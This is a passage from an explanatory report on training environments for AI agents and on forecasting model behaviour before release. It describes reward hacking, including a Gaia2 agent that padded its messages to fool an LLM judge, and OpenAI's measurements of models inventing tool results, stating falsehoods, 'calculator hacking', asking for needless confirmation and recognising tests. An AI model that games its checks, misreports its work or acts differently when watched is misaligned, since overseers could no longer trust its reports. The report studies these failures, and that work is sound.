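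This helps explain why plain randomization did as well as the regret-based methods when several robots shared a space. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success on random levels. Most also performed similarly on hand-designed mazes like those in the earlier studies, which conflicts with the clear lead Parker-Holder and colleagues found for ACCEL. The two groups used different software and test levels, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

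The goal of high regret survived the test better than the estimates did. When Rutherford and colleagues restricted practice to solvable levels and chose those with the highest failure rate, which is close to true regret, the agents did well. When they removed the restriction, the same rule selected impossible levels and the agents did poorly. This version with perfect knowledge is unavailable in most applications, so they proposed a substitute called learnability. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a level, its learnability is

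*p*(1 − *p*).

Learnability is the product of two factors: the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and the room for improvement. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. In the default version, the program tries the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the agent's practice is on these levels and the rest is on new random ones.

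To test the result, the researchers ran each agent ten times on 10,000 new, solvable levels, then reran it on the small percentage where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first runs would not count as a weakness. Agents trained on learnable levels had the highest success rates on their own worst levels, including in XLand-Minigrid, a simple grid-based relative of XLand. But the test levels came from a random generator like the one used in training, so the results don't show how well the agents would do in conditions outside that generator's range.

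Learnability has a blind spot of its own, which four made-up levels illustrate. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Failure rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Half learned | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Solvable but never yet solved | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The third level has the highest regret but no learnability. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection to learnability and instead trains a classifier to predict which conditions are feasible. The paper also criticizes PAIRED's two-agent estimate because training a good antagonist uses up practice that could have covered more environments. However, an agent that never succeeds on a level may get no useful signal from it,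 and may first have to learn the missing skill on easier levels. This supports using learnability only if such easier levels exist.

*No Regrets* limits its method to tasks that are either solved or not, in environments without random events. Measuring success rates also takes many extra attempts, which is practical in a fast grid simulation but much less so in a slow one. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) accepts that the older scores favor levels the agent already solves often, and attributes this to the scores avoiding impossible levels only indirectly, by rewarding high returns. Its replacement estimates the best achievable performance from the agent's return predictions and sets the score to zero when a level appears unsolvable. *TRACED* (2025) also keeps regret as the target but adds information about the environment's transitions.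 Others, such as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), have adopted learnability. No rule has become standard, and a developer who uses one still needs to compare it with plain randomization.

### Practice worlds from learned models

All these methods search among environments that someone has programmed. A world model, by contrast, is a neural network that learns from recordings to imitate an environment. Given the recent images and the agent's action, it predicts what the agent will see next. Repeating this step produces an environment an agent can act in, without anyone having written rules for its physics.

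In August 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Genie 3, which creates such worlds from text descriptions. The company says it hopes Genie 3 will provide an "unlimited curriculum" for training agents. Users can change the weather or add objects while the world is running, and Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* suggests using these changes to prepare agents for unexpected situations. In January 2026, the company opened an experimental version to paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

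The company has also trained an agent in these worlds. SIMA 2 is built on Google DeepMind's Gemini language model and plays video games using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the company first trained the agent in programmed environments and commercial games, then tested it in games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor did so in only two. People new to Minecraft succeeded in only about 19% of first attempts on a sample of the tasks. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, however, so the game was not entirely unknown to the agent.

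The team divided worlds generated by Genie 3 into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. One Gemini model proposed tasks, mostly finding things, and another scored videos of SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

City streets and forests look very different, so the agent did not merely memorize its practice worlds. But Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds and Gemini did the scoring in both, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to all of Genie 3's worlds or a consistent bias in Gemini's scoring. The SIMA Team did not test whether this practice helped outside Genie 3.

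Other tests have gone further. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained robot policies inside seven world models and then tested the policies in an ordinary physics simulator. It also used policies from the two best models on a real robot arm.

| Test | Before practice | After practice in a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Click a bell (physics simulator) | 43.75% | 75.00% |
| Adjust a bottle (physics simulator) | 55.08% | 70.70% |
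| Lift a bottle (real robot) | 10% | 25% and 30% |

The first two rows give success rates for the best world model on each task. The starting policies had learned from demonstrations, and practice in any of the seven world models improved them. The figures are the highest each policy reached during training, so they somewhat overstate performance. The learned models were useful, but policies trained directly in the physics simulator did better still. The last row measures progress through the stages of a task, and 30% progress is far short of reliably lifting a bottle.

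Learned world models are attractive mainly where no good simulator exists. *World-Gymnast* (2026) starts practice from a picture of a new scene, without expert demonstrations from that scene. Developers can also combine world models with the selection methods described above, as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) does with prioritized level replay. Waymo has its own world model for driving.

### Why a generator cannot supply what its data lacks

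A world model is trained to match recordings. Suppose none of them show a wheeled robot braking on ice. One model might predict that the robot slides 10 centimeters and another that it slides 2 meters. Both can fit the recordings equally well, so the data can't show which is right. A developer who asks for an icy street will get one that looks convincing, but the robot will practice with whatever sliding distance the model predicts. Generating more icy streets would not help, because they would all use the same guess.

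A generator can still recombine parts of its data into many situations that nobody has recorded. If it has learned how cars slide on ice and how robots brake on dry ground, its prediction of how a robot brakes on ice may be roughly right. But only new evidence, such as a measurement on real ice, can show whether a particular combination is accurate. A developer's request can specify ice, but it seldom includes the physics needed to simulate it.

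Selecting levels by regret does not remove this limit, since the program calculates regret from returns inside the generated world. If the model wrongly makes a shortcut across ice safe, an agent that walks around the ice appears to have high regret, and further practice teaches it to take the shortcut. Genie 3's worlds also stay largely consistent for only several minutes, and its memory of specific changes lasts up to a minute, so they are poor practice for a task in which an early mistake causes trouble an hour later.

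## How are practice worlds built for agents that use software and deal with people?

Most practice environments for language-model agents consist of ordinary code and small databases, with scripted or simulated people added. They are built this way because software is easier to imitate accurately than the physical world. A copy can follow the same rules as the original program, while an error in a generated street, such as the wrong friction, can go unnoticed.

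### A refund request from start to finish

Suppose a shop wants to train an agent to handle refunds. The environment needs a starting state, which is the data the agent will find. Here it is a database containing an order for $60 headphones, delivered nine days ago, and a policy that allows refunds within 30 days. The agent also needs tools that only read data, such as one that looks up an order, and tools that change it, such as one that issues a refund.

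A simulated user makes the request, either from a fixed script or through a second language model that has instructions about who it is and what it wants. Events are changes that come from outside the agent, such as a new email or an updated tool. Finally, a checker decides whether the agent completed the task and converts that decision into a reward. One practice run might go as follows:

1. The simulated customer writes that the headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund.
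2. The agent looks up the order and reads the policy.
3. An event changes the refund tool. Until now it required an order number and an amount, but it now requires a reason code as well.
4. The agent calls the tool with the old fields and receives an error about a missing parameter.
5. The agent reads the tool's new description, chooses the code for damaged goods and tries again.
6. The checker compares the database before and after the run. It looks for one refund of $60 on the right order and no other changes.

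An agent that ignored the error and told the customer the money was on its way would fail, because the database would show no refund. An agent that called the tool twice might fail by refunding the order twice.

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure. A tool call in the wrong format ends the run with a reward of −1. In the refund task, this rule should not apply to a call that merely uses outdated fields, because ending the run would prevent the agent from practicing how to recover from the error.

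Their agent attempts each task 16 times, and the learning algorithm compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward *R* gets the score

*A* = (*R* − *R̄*) / σ,

where *R̄* is the average reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four attempts succeed and twelve fail with a reward of 0, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail in the same way, there is nothing to compare and the agent learns nothing. When rewards are only 0 or 1, σ² equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is the learnability measure that Rutherford and colleagues use to choose levels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents of three sizes never solved 24 to 28% of the tasks at any point in training.

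### Copies, generated programs and simulated tools

Copying a real application lets the agent practice with the layout and rules it will later encounter, but someone has to build each copy and update it when the original changes. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes replicas of four websites, including the recipe site Allrecipes and the code-hosting site GitHub. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) models professional work and uses success criteria written by experts. It argues that generated data can contain artificial patterns that limit how well skills transfer. Language models can now do some of the copying, as in *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), which automatically generates imitations of real apps.

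Language models can also write new applications in bulk. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel services. For each one, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, then a database that could support them, then the tools and the checking code. A program ran each piece of code and returned any error message to GPT-5 for correction. The average application had 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and cost about 57 cents in model fees.

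Because these applications store their data in a database, a refund issued early in a task is still recorded 20 steps later. But their code is generated, and two language models that reviewed a sample of 100 applications reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them. According to these reviews, the bugs made 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible. In training, only about 4% of runs ended in an environment error. *Agent-World* (2026) takes a similar approach but fills its databases with information collected from the web.

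A tool simulator is a program, often a language model, that answers an agent's tool calls in place of the real system, so it needs no application. ToolEmu used a language model this way in 2023 to look for risky behavior in agents. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026), the simulator checks that the call is valid and returns an error if a required field is missing. Otherwise it generates a realistic result. It also rates how well the call serves the user, with a reward of −1, 0 or 1.

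*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) proposes replacing environment-specific code with such simulators. This saves engineering work but requires a model call at every step, which makes training slower and more expensive. The simulator may also be inconsistent, for instance confirming a refund and later showing the order as unrefunded. *SynthTools* (2025) therefore tests which tools the model can imitate reliably and discards the others. OpenAI and the bank Nubank also use simulated tools or customers to predict failures before release.

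In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained a world model specifically for this job on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The model works in text and starts from a written description of the environment, so designers can change the environment by adding a sentence. In one example, a computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, and a software package downloads normally but then fails to install. Making the same change in a generated program would require new code.

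A judge model scored how closely the predictions matched the output of real systems, from 0 to 100. The team's best model averaged 58.7, barely above GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on web search, where an accurate answer depends on the current content of the web. The scores combine accuracy with qualities such as format and style, so they are not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

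### How designers add change on purpose

Some changes make a task harder without altering the correct outcome. In the refund example, the shop still owes one $60 refund after the tool gains a new field, so the old checker still works. The same is true if designers rename the tool, make a call fail at random or send the agent irrelevant emails. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from tasks with reliable solutions and adds ambiguous requests, distracting tools and altered tool outputs, while keeping the correct answer known.

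A change of policy can alter the correct outcome. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to seven while the agent is working, the nine-day-old order no longer qualifies, and the checker has to reward a polite refusal. Designers who add such a change must therefore also update the outcome the checker expects. They also need to decide whether the new policy applies to requests that are already open, which the shop itself may not have settled.

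To test whether an agent notices a policy change, designers have to schedule the change after the agent has read the old policy, because an agent that starts after the change can just read the new version. Events that arrive mid-task can also carry prompt injections, which makes the exercise a security test.

### Gaia2, a simulated phone with a running clock

Most earlier environments for language-model agents changed only when the agent acted. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a test whose environment also changes by itself. The test runs on a platform that Meta introduced in *ARE* (2025). The main environment is a simulated phone with 101 tools and 12 apps, including email, calendar, shopping and taxis. There are 1,120 scenarios and ten fictional phone owners, each with a consistent set of contacts, messages and appointments.

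In one scenario, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father. The agent asks the mother in a chat app, but she replies by email, so the agent has to notice the email notification, stop searching the chat and forward the password. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates its output. When the agent chooses to wait, the simulation skips ahead to the next event, so a scenario lasting hours can finish in minutes.

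People wrote the expected solution to each scenario as a set of actions that change something. The checker compares only the agent's changes with the solution, so the agent can read as much as it likes. Details such as which email to answer must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is acceptable. The checker also verifies that the actions occur in an allowed order. If timing matters, an action can come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

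The table shows the percentage of scenarios that four models completed, averaged over three runs.

| Type of difficulty | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: many changes in the right order | 69.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 34.2 |
| Search: combining facts from several apps | 79.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
| Ambiguity: impossible or unclear requests | 51.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 | 8.3 |
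| Adaptability: reacting to replies and cancellations | 40.4 | 42.1 | 17.5 | 24.0 |
| Time: acting at the right moment | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Noise: tool failures, changed tools, distractions | 35.4 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Agent to agent: working through other agents | 17.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Overall | 42.1 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 scored 0% on time-sensitive tasks, more because it was slow than because it misunderstood them. When Froger and colleagues paused the environment's clock while models were thinking, GPT-5's score rose to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's, without extended thinking, rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. An environment that waits for the agent would not have revealed this weakness.

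The noise scores come from a different mix of tasks than the execution scores, so the gap between those rows does not measure the effect of noise. A separate comparison used the same 160 scenarios at every noise level. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 31.2% of them without noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the standard level and 8.1% at the highest. The slight rise at the low level is probably due to chance. The highest level cut the success rate by about three-quarters compared with no noise. The noise combined renamed or restructured tools, failed calls and irrelevant messages, so the experiment does not show how much the tool changes alone reduced success.

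Gaia2 is also easier than real work in some ways. Users ask the agent to report unclear requests, which real customers seldom do. In scenarios with several turns, the next turn usually starts only if the agent's previous turn passes the checker, so the agent rarely has to continue after a mistake it hasn't noticed. The checker can also be too strict. If the expected solution uses one messaging app and the agent sends the same message through another, the agent fails.

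These results describe models from 2025. In June 2026, GPT-5 (high) still led Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* with 42.1%, and the newest entry was from September 2025. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (*SCLATE*, October 2026) reran 50 of the time and adaptability scenarios on a new Apple platform, using Claude Haiku 4.5. With seven runs per scenario, results from the new platform and the original disagreed about as often as two runs on the same platform. This supports the new platform's accuracy as a copy of the original, and it also means that a single run is weak evidence about an agent.

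Apple's platform can skip idle time over much longer periods, compressing a month of simulated work into hours. One of its tests covers 30 working days and depends on what the agent remembers from earlier sessions. Running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, Haiku 4.5 answered 40.2% of the test correctly without memory, 46.0% with the software's own memory and 69.7% with an outside memory system called Mem0. Other models did best with different combinations of software and memory. Results from practice with one memory system may therefore not hold for an agent released with another.

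### Does the practice carry over to unfamiliar and live software?

Wang and colleagues compared generated programs with a tool simulator by training agents of three sizes on the same tasks and tools, using either their generated programs or GPT-5 as the simulator. They then tested the agents on three benchmarks not used in training. BFCLv3 measures whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench consists of customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online services such as maps and financial data. The sizes are in billions of parameters, and the scores are percentages.

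| Benchmark | Agent size | Before practice | After practice with a tool simulator | After practice in generated programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14 | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
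| MCP-Universe | 8 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Practice in generated programs raised all nine scores, while practice with the simulator left five of them unchanged or lower. The programs probably helped more because they respond consistently, but the rewards may also have differed, since a tool simulator has no real database for a checker to inspect. Some gains were tiny. The smallest agent's percentages on MCP-Universe correspond to a rise from 11 to 12 successes out of 179 tasks. On BFCLv3, the eight-billion-parameter agent improved by 26.7 points on the simplest tasks but only 1.1 on the hardest.

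The number of practice environments mattered, as it does in domain randomization. When Wang and colleagues used only ten applications, performance fell sharply, probably because the agent learned the peculiarities of those applications. Performance improved with 100 applications and again with 526. The source of the tasks may matter too. Training on EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 generated environments, produced higher τ²-bench scores than training on Wang and colleagues' environments. The eight-billion-parameter agent scored 39.4% on τ²-bench after EnvScaler training, but its BFCLv3 score fell from 53.8% to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's tasks overlap with those in τ²-bench.

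The Qwen Team found that practice with a tool simulator can help an agent more when the simulator has more guidance. After ordinary practice, an agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 real applications, went from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the team gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, including errors to introduce and results to withhold, the score rose to 36.1%. On MCPMark, another test of real tools, the agent scored 21.5% before practice, 24.6% after ordinary practice and 33.8% after practice with the instructions. The instructions also described a successful final state, so the improvement may come from more accurate simulator responses as well as from the added difficulties.

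For web search, the team used fictional worlds in which the simulator invented every page and fact, so the agent could not answer from memory and had no reason to confuse invented results with real ones. Over 60 training steps, its score on a test of real web searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3 out of 100, while an agent that practiced with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulator deliberately left answers out of its search summaries, and the agent trained on it went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to opening 4.0. The agent trained on live search went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information. Habits learned in a simulator can therefore make an agent slower in real use.

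*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents in fictional worlds written entirely by fixed rules, without a language model, and their skills transferred to real search. It also compared agents on two tests, one with real facts and one with invented facts. Training on real-world data preserved or widened the gap between their scores on the two tests, while training in fictional worlds closed it. This suggests that agents in the fictional worlds learned to search rather than rely on what they already knew.

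Training on copies of websites and apps can improve an agent's performance on the real ones. In *Fara-1.5*, training on the four website replicas raised success on the live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%. The developers had modeled the replicas on the test sites, so the result is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar sites. In *GUI-GENESIS*, agents trained in synthetic apps succeeded in 42.28% of tasks on real apps, compared with 40.94% for agents trained on the real apps. The paper attributes this lead to noise in real-world training, but the lead is only two tasks out of 149 (63 successes versus 61). The stronger finding is that synthetic practice worked about as well as real practice, and both improved on the untrained agent's 36.91%.

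Practice seems to help more when it resembles the tasks an agent will later face, even if it doesn't copy them exactly. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that agents improved on three outside web benchmarks after practicing on verified synthetic sites. They improved most on the two benchmarks whose structure was most like that of the practice tasks.

### When a checker can be satisfied without doing the task

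Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that does not accomplish what the designers wanted. Suppose the refund checker reads only the conversation and approves whenever the agent says it has issued the refund. Training would then favor agents that make this claim, whether or not they call the tool. A perfect copy of the shop's software would not prevent this, because the fault is in the checker.

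When Froger and colleagues used an early version of Gaia2's checker for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit it. In search tasks, the checker examines only one action, the message containing the answer, and a language model judges its wording. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated strings of code. In one example, the judge approved a message that contained no meaningful information. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on message style.

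The learning rule can give a rare false approval a large influence on training. If all 16 attempts at a task fail but the checker wrongly approves one, that attempt gets a score of +3.87, more than twice the +1.73 each success gets when four of 16 attempts succeed. On a hard task, where real successes are rare, the wrongly approved attempt may be the only positive example.

A checker's accuracy before training can therefore be misleading. On 450 attempts that people had labeled, 99% of those approved by Gaia2's checker were correct, compared with 53% of those approved by a language model judging alone. But these attempts came from running various models on the test, and reinforcement learning changes which attempts the checker has to grade. If the checker approves some kind of wrong answer, the agent will learn to produce more of it.

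Checking the database directly closes the most obvious loopholes, but code can also reject correct work when the environment has a bug. Wang and colleagues trained their eight-billion-parameter agent separately with each of three checkers. It scored 55.5% on BFCLv3 after training with only a language model judging its attempts, 60.0% with only code checking the database, and 65.9% with a language model that also received the results of the code's checks.

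The same project gives some evidence on whether a habit learned from a flawed reward spreads to other tasks. Its rewards always encouraged tool calls, and its practice tasks never required the agent to refuse. In the BFCLv3 category that tests whether a model avoids made-up or unsuitable calls, the eight-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% after training, although its overall score rose. Wang and colleagues consider the reward the likely cause. The effect was not consistent, since the scores of the smaller and larger agents changed by less than half a point. It was also milder than deceiving a checker, because the agent had learned to do something that was always right in the practice tasks but sometimes wrong elsewhere.

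## How well does a rehearsal predict what happens after release?

A rehearsal can serve one purpose well and another badly. A shop that rehearses two versions of its refund agent may only want to know which one will serve real customers better. In that case, both scores can be too high, as long as they are too high by similar amounts. If the shop wants to know how many refunds in 10,000 will go to the wrong order, the error rate in the rehearsal has to match the rate in real use. If it wants to find failures that nobody has thought to count, the rehearsal has to produce such a failure and someone has to notice it.

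To check any of them, researchers need results from both the rehearsal and real use. Three studies from 2026 collected both for ChatGPT, a bank's customer-service agents and the lights in a smart home.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI rehearses a launch by giving the unreleased model conversations that people have already had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, who all work at OpenAI, describe the procedure in five steps:

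1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and add any that turn up to the list of known categories.
4. Have a grader model label every reply for each category. The share of flagged replies is the forecast for that category.
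5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

With random sampling, ordinary requests appear about as often as they do in real use. The simulation covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

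The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call. The same graders label both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison tests whether the simulation predicts the graders' labels, but not whether those labels are correct.

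### Which problems become more common?

The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues made this forecast by comparing the simulated rates of the old and new models. Their baseline was one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. That test covers nine categories of harmful content, so three launches gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

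Extremism accounts for much of the gap between the simulation and the difficult prompts. None of the models failed on the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show whether the rate would rise or fall, and Williams and colleagues counted all three launches as misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven of ten. Counting the misses is fair, since a test that always returns zero can't warn of a rise. But the simulated extremism rates were only one or two in 100,000, so a few replies determined whether the simulation got the direction right.

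The 1.5-fold threshold also depends on the real change, which nobody knows before release. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts were right 16 times. The simulation also covers categories for which nobody has assembled difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

### How common will each problem be?

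The launch of GPT-5.4 was the strictest test of the predicted rates. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the launch. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the launch but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. The table shows five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

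| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where it accurately forecast a threefold rise. The largest error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate when the actual rate tripled.

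OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the launches studied. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though this is partly because some problems are much more common than others.

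A harder standard is whether the simulation beats the assumption that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. To compare the two forecasts, the researchers scored each by how probable it made the observed count. If the graders flag *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of "no change" (p = 0.66). Most of the loss came from two categories, false facts and calculator hacking.

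The simulation helped more when rates changed substantially. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, its error, measured as a ratio, was smaller than the error from predicting no change. The same was true in only three of the other nine categories. A developer might therefore ignore small predicted changes and act on large ones, though the study did not test such a rule.

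The simulation predicted rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the competing estimates after seeing the outcomes. The original March forecasts were not significantly more accurate than either competing method. So the evidence that the simulation can predict the direction of large changes is stronger than the evidence that it can predict rates.

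### Separating a poor simulation from a change in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people bring different requests to the new model. The researchers separated these errors after the launch by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let *A* be the model's real rate, *B* its simulated rate on its own conversations, and *C* its simulated rate on the older model's conversations, which is the forecast. Then

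*C*/*A* = (*B*/*A*) × (*C*/*B*).

*A* and *B* use the same model and traffic, so a *B*/*A* ratio other than 1 indicates a flaw in the simulated environment. *B* and *C* differ only in the source of the conversations, so *C*/*B* shows the effect of using old traffic. Suppose the rates are *A* = 10, *B* = 20 and *C* = 12 per 100,000. The environment doubles the rate and the old traffic multiplies it by 0.6, so the forecast is only 20% too high. These two sizable errors mostly cancel, but they might not at the next launch.

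For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

Changes in traffic still matter. A typical category's rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. This suggests rehearsing with the most recent conversations, although some of the variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during those periods.

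A developer can measure the environment error before a launch by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5.5, the median environment error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. These figures exclude the effect of new traffic, so they do not measure the error of a complete forecast. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 itself, but it could not check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation too much. Frequent improvements to a rehearsal make it harder to build a record of its accuracy.

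### Finding a failure that is not on the list

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no category for it when that model launched. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1 and found that the search would have revealed the behavior before release. This is evidence that replay can find new failures, but it is only one case, and the researchers already knew about it. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behavior they tracked in GPT-5.1, so the result is weak evidence that replay would find rarer or subtler ones.

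The same method later underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. The method can reveal a behavior if it produces enough examples for someone to notice the pattern, but it can forecast the rate accurately only if those examples occur as often as they will after release.

The search found no new kind of misbehavior in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers calculate that they would probably have found any that occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming the search detects every behavior that appears at least ten times. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses red-teaming for rare but severe failures.

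Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would have the higher rate of a problem 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but much less useful for deciding on a launch.

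### Do replayed conversations look like tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognize when it is being tested, which can distort results if the model then behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 a set of finished conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. The copy relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seemed to come from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

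The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested or overseen. In conventional alignment tests, which look for behavior such as scheming or cheating, the model stated that it was in a test in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight in 62 to 76% of test cases and 0.12% of real conversations. On both measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

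In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. Before a real launch, the new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies. A capable model might recognize the difference in style, and the comparison does not rule that out.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replay is harder for an agent because its next step may depend on the state of files, websites and other programs. An unreleased agent connected to live systems could cause the damage that the rehearsal is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a tool simulator, which they tested on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

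They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- The original run, so that an identical tool call could get the same result, including any connection failure.
- The code as it had stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of cases. With all four kinds of help, it picked the simulated one in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

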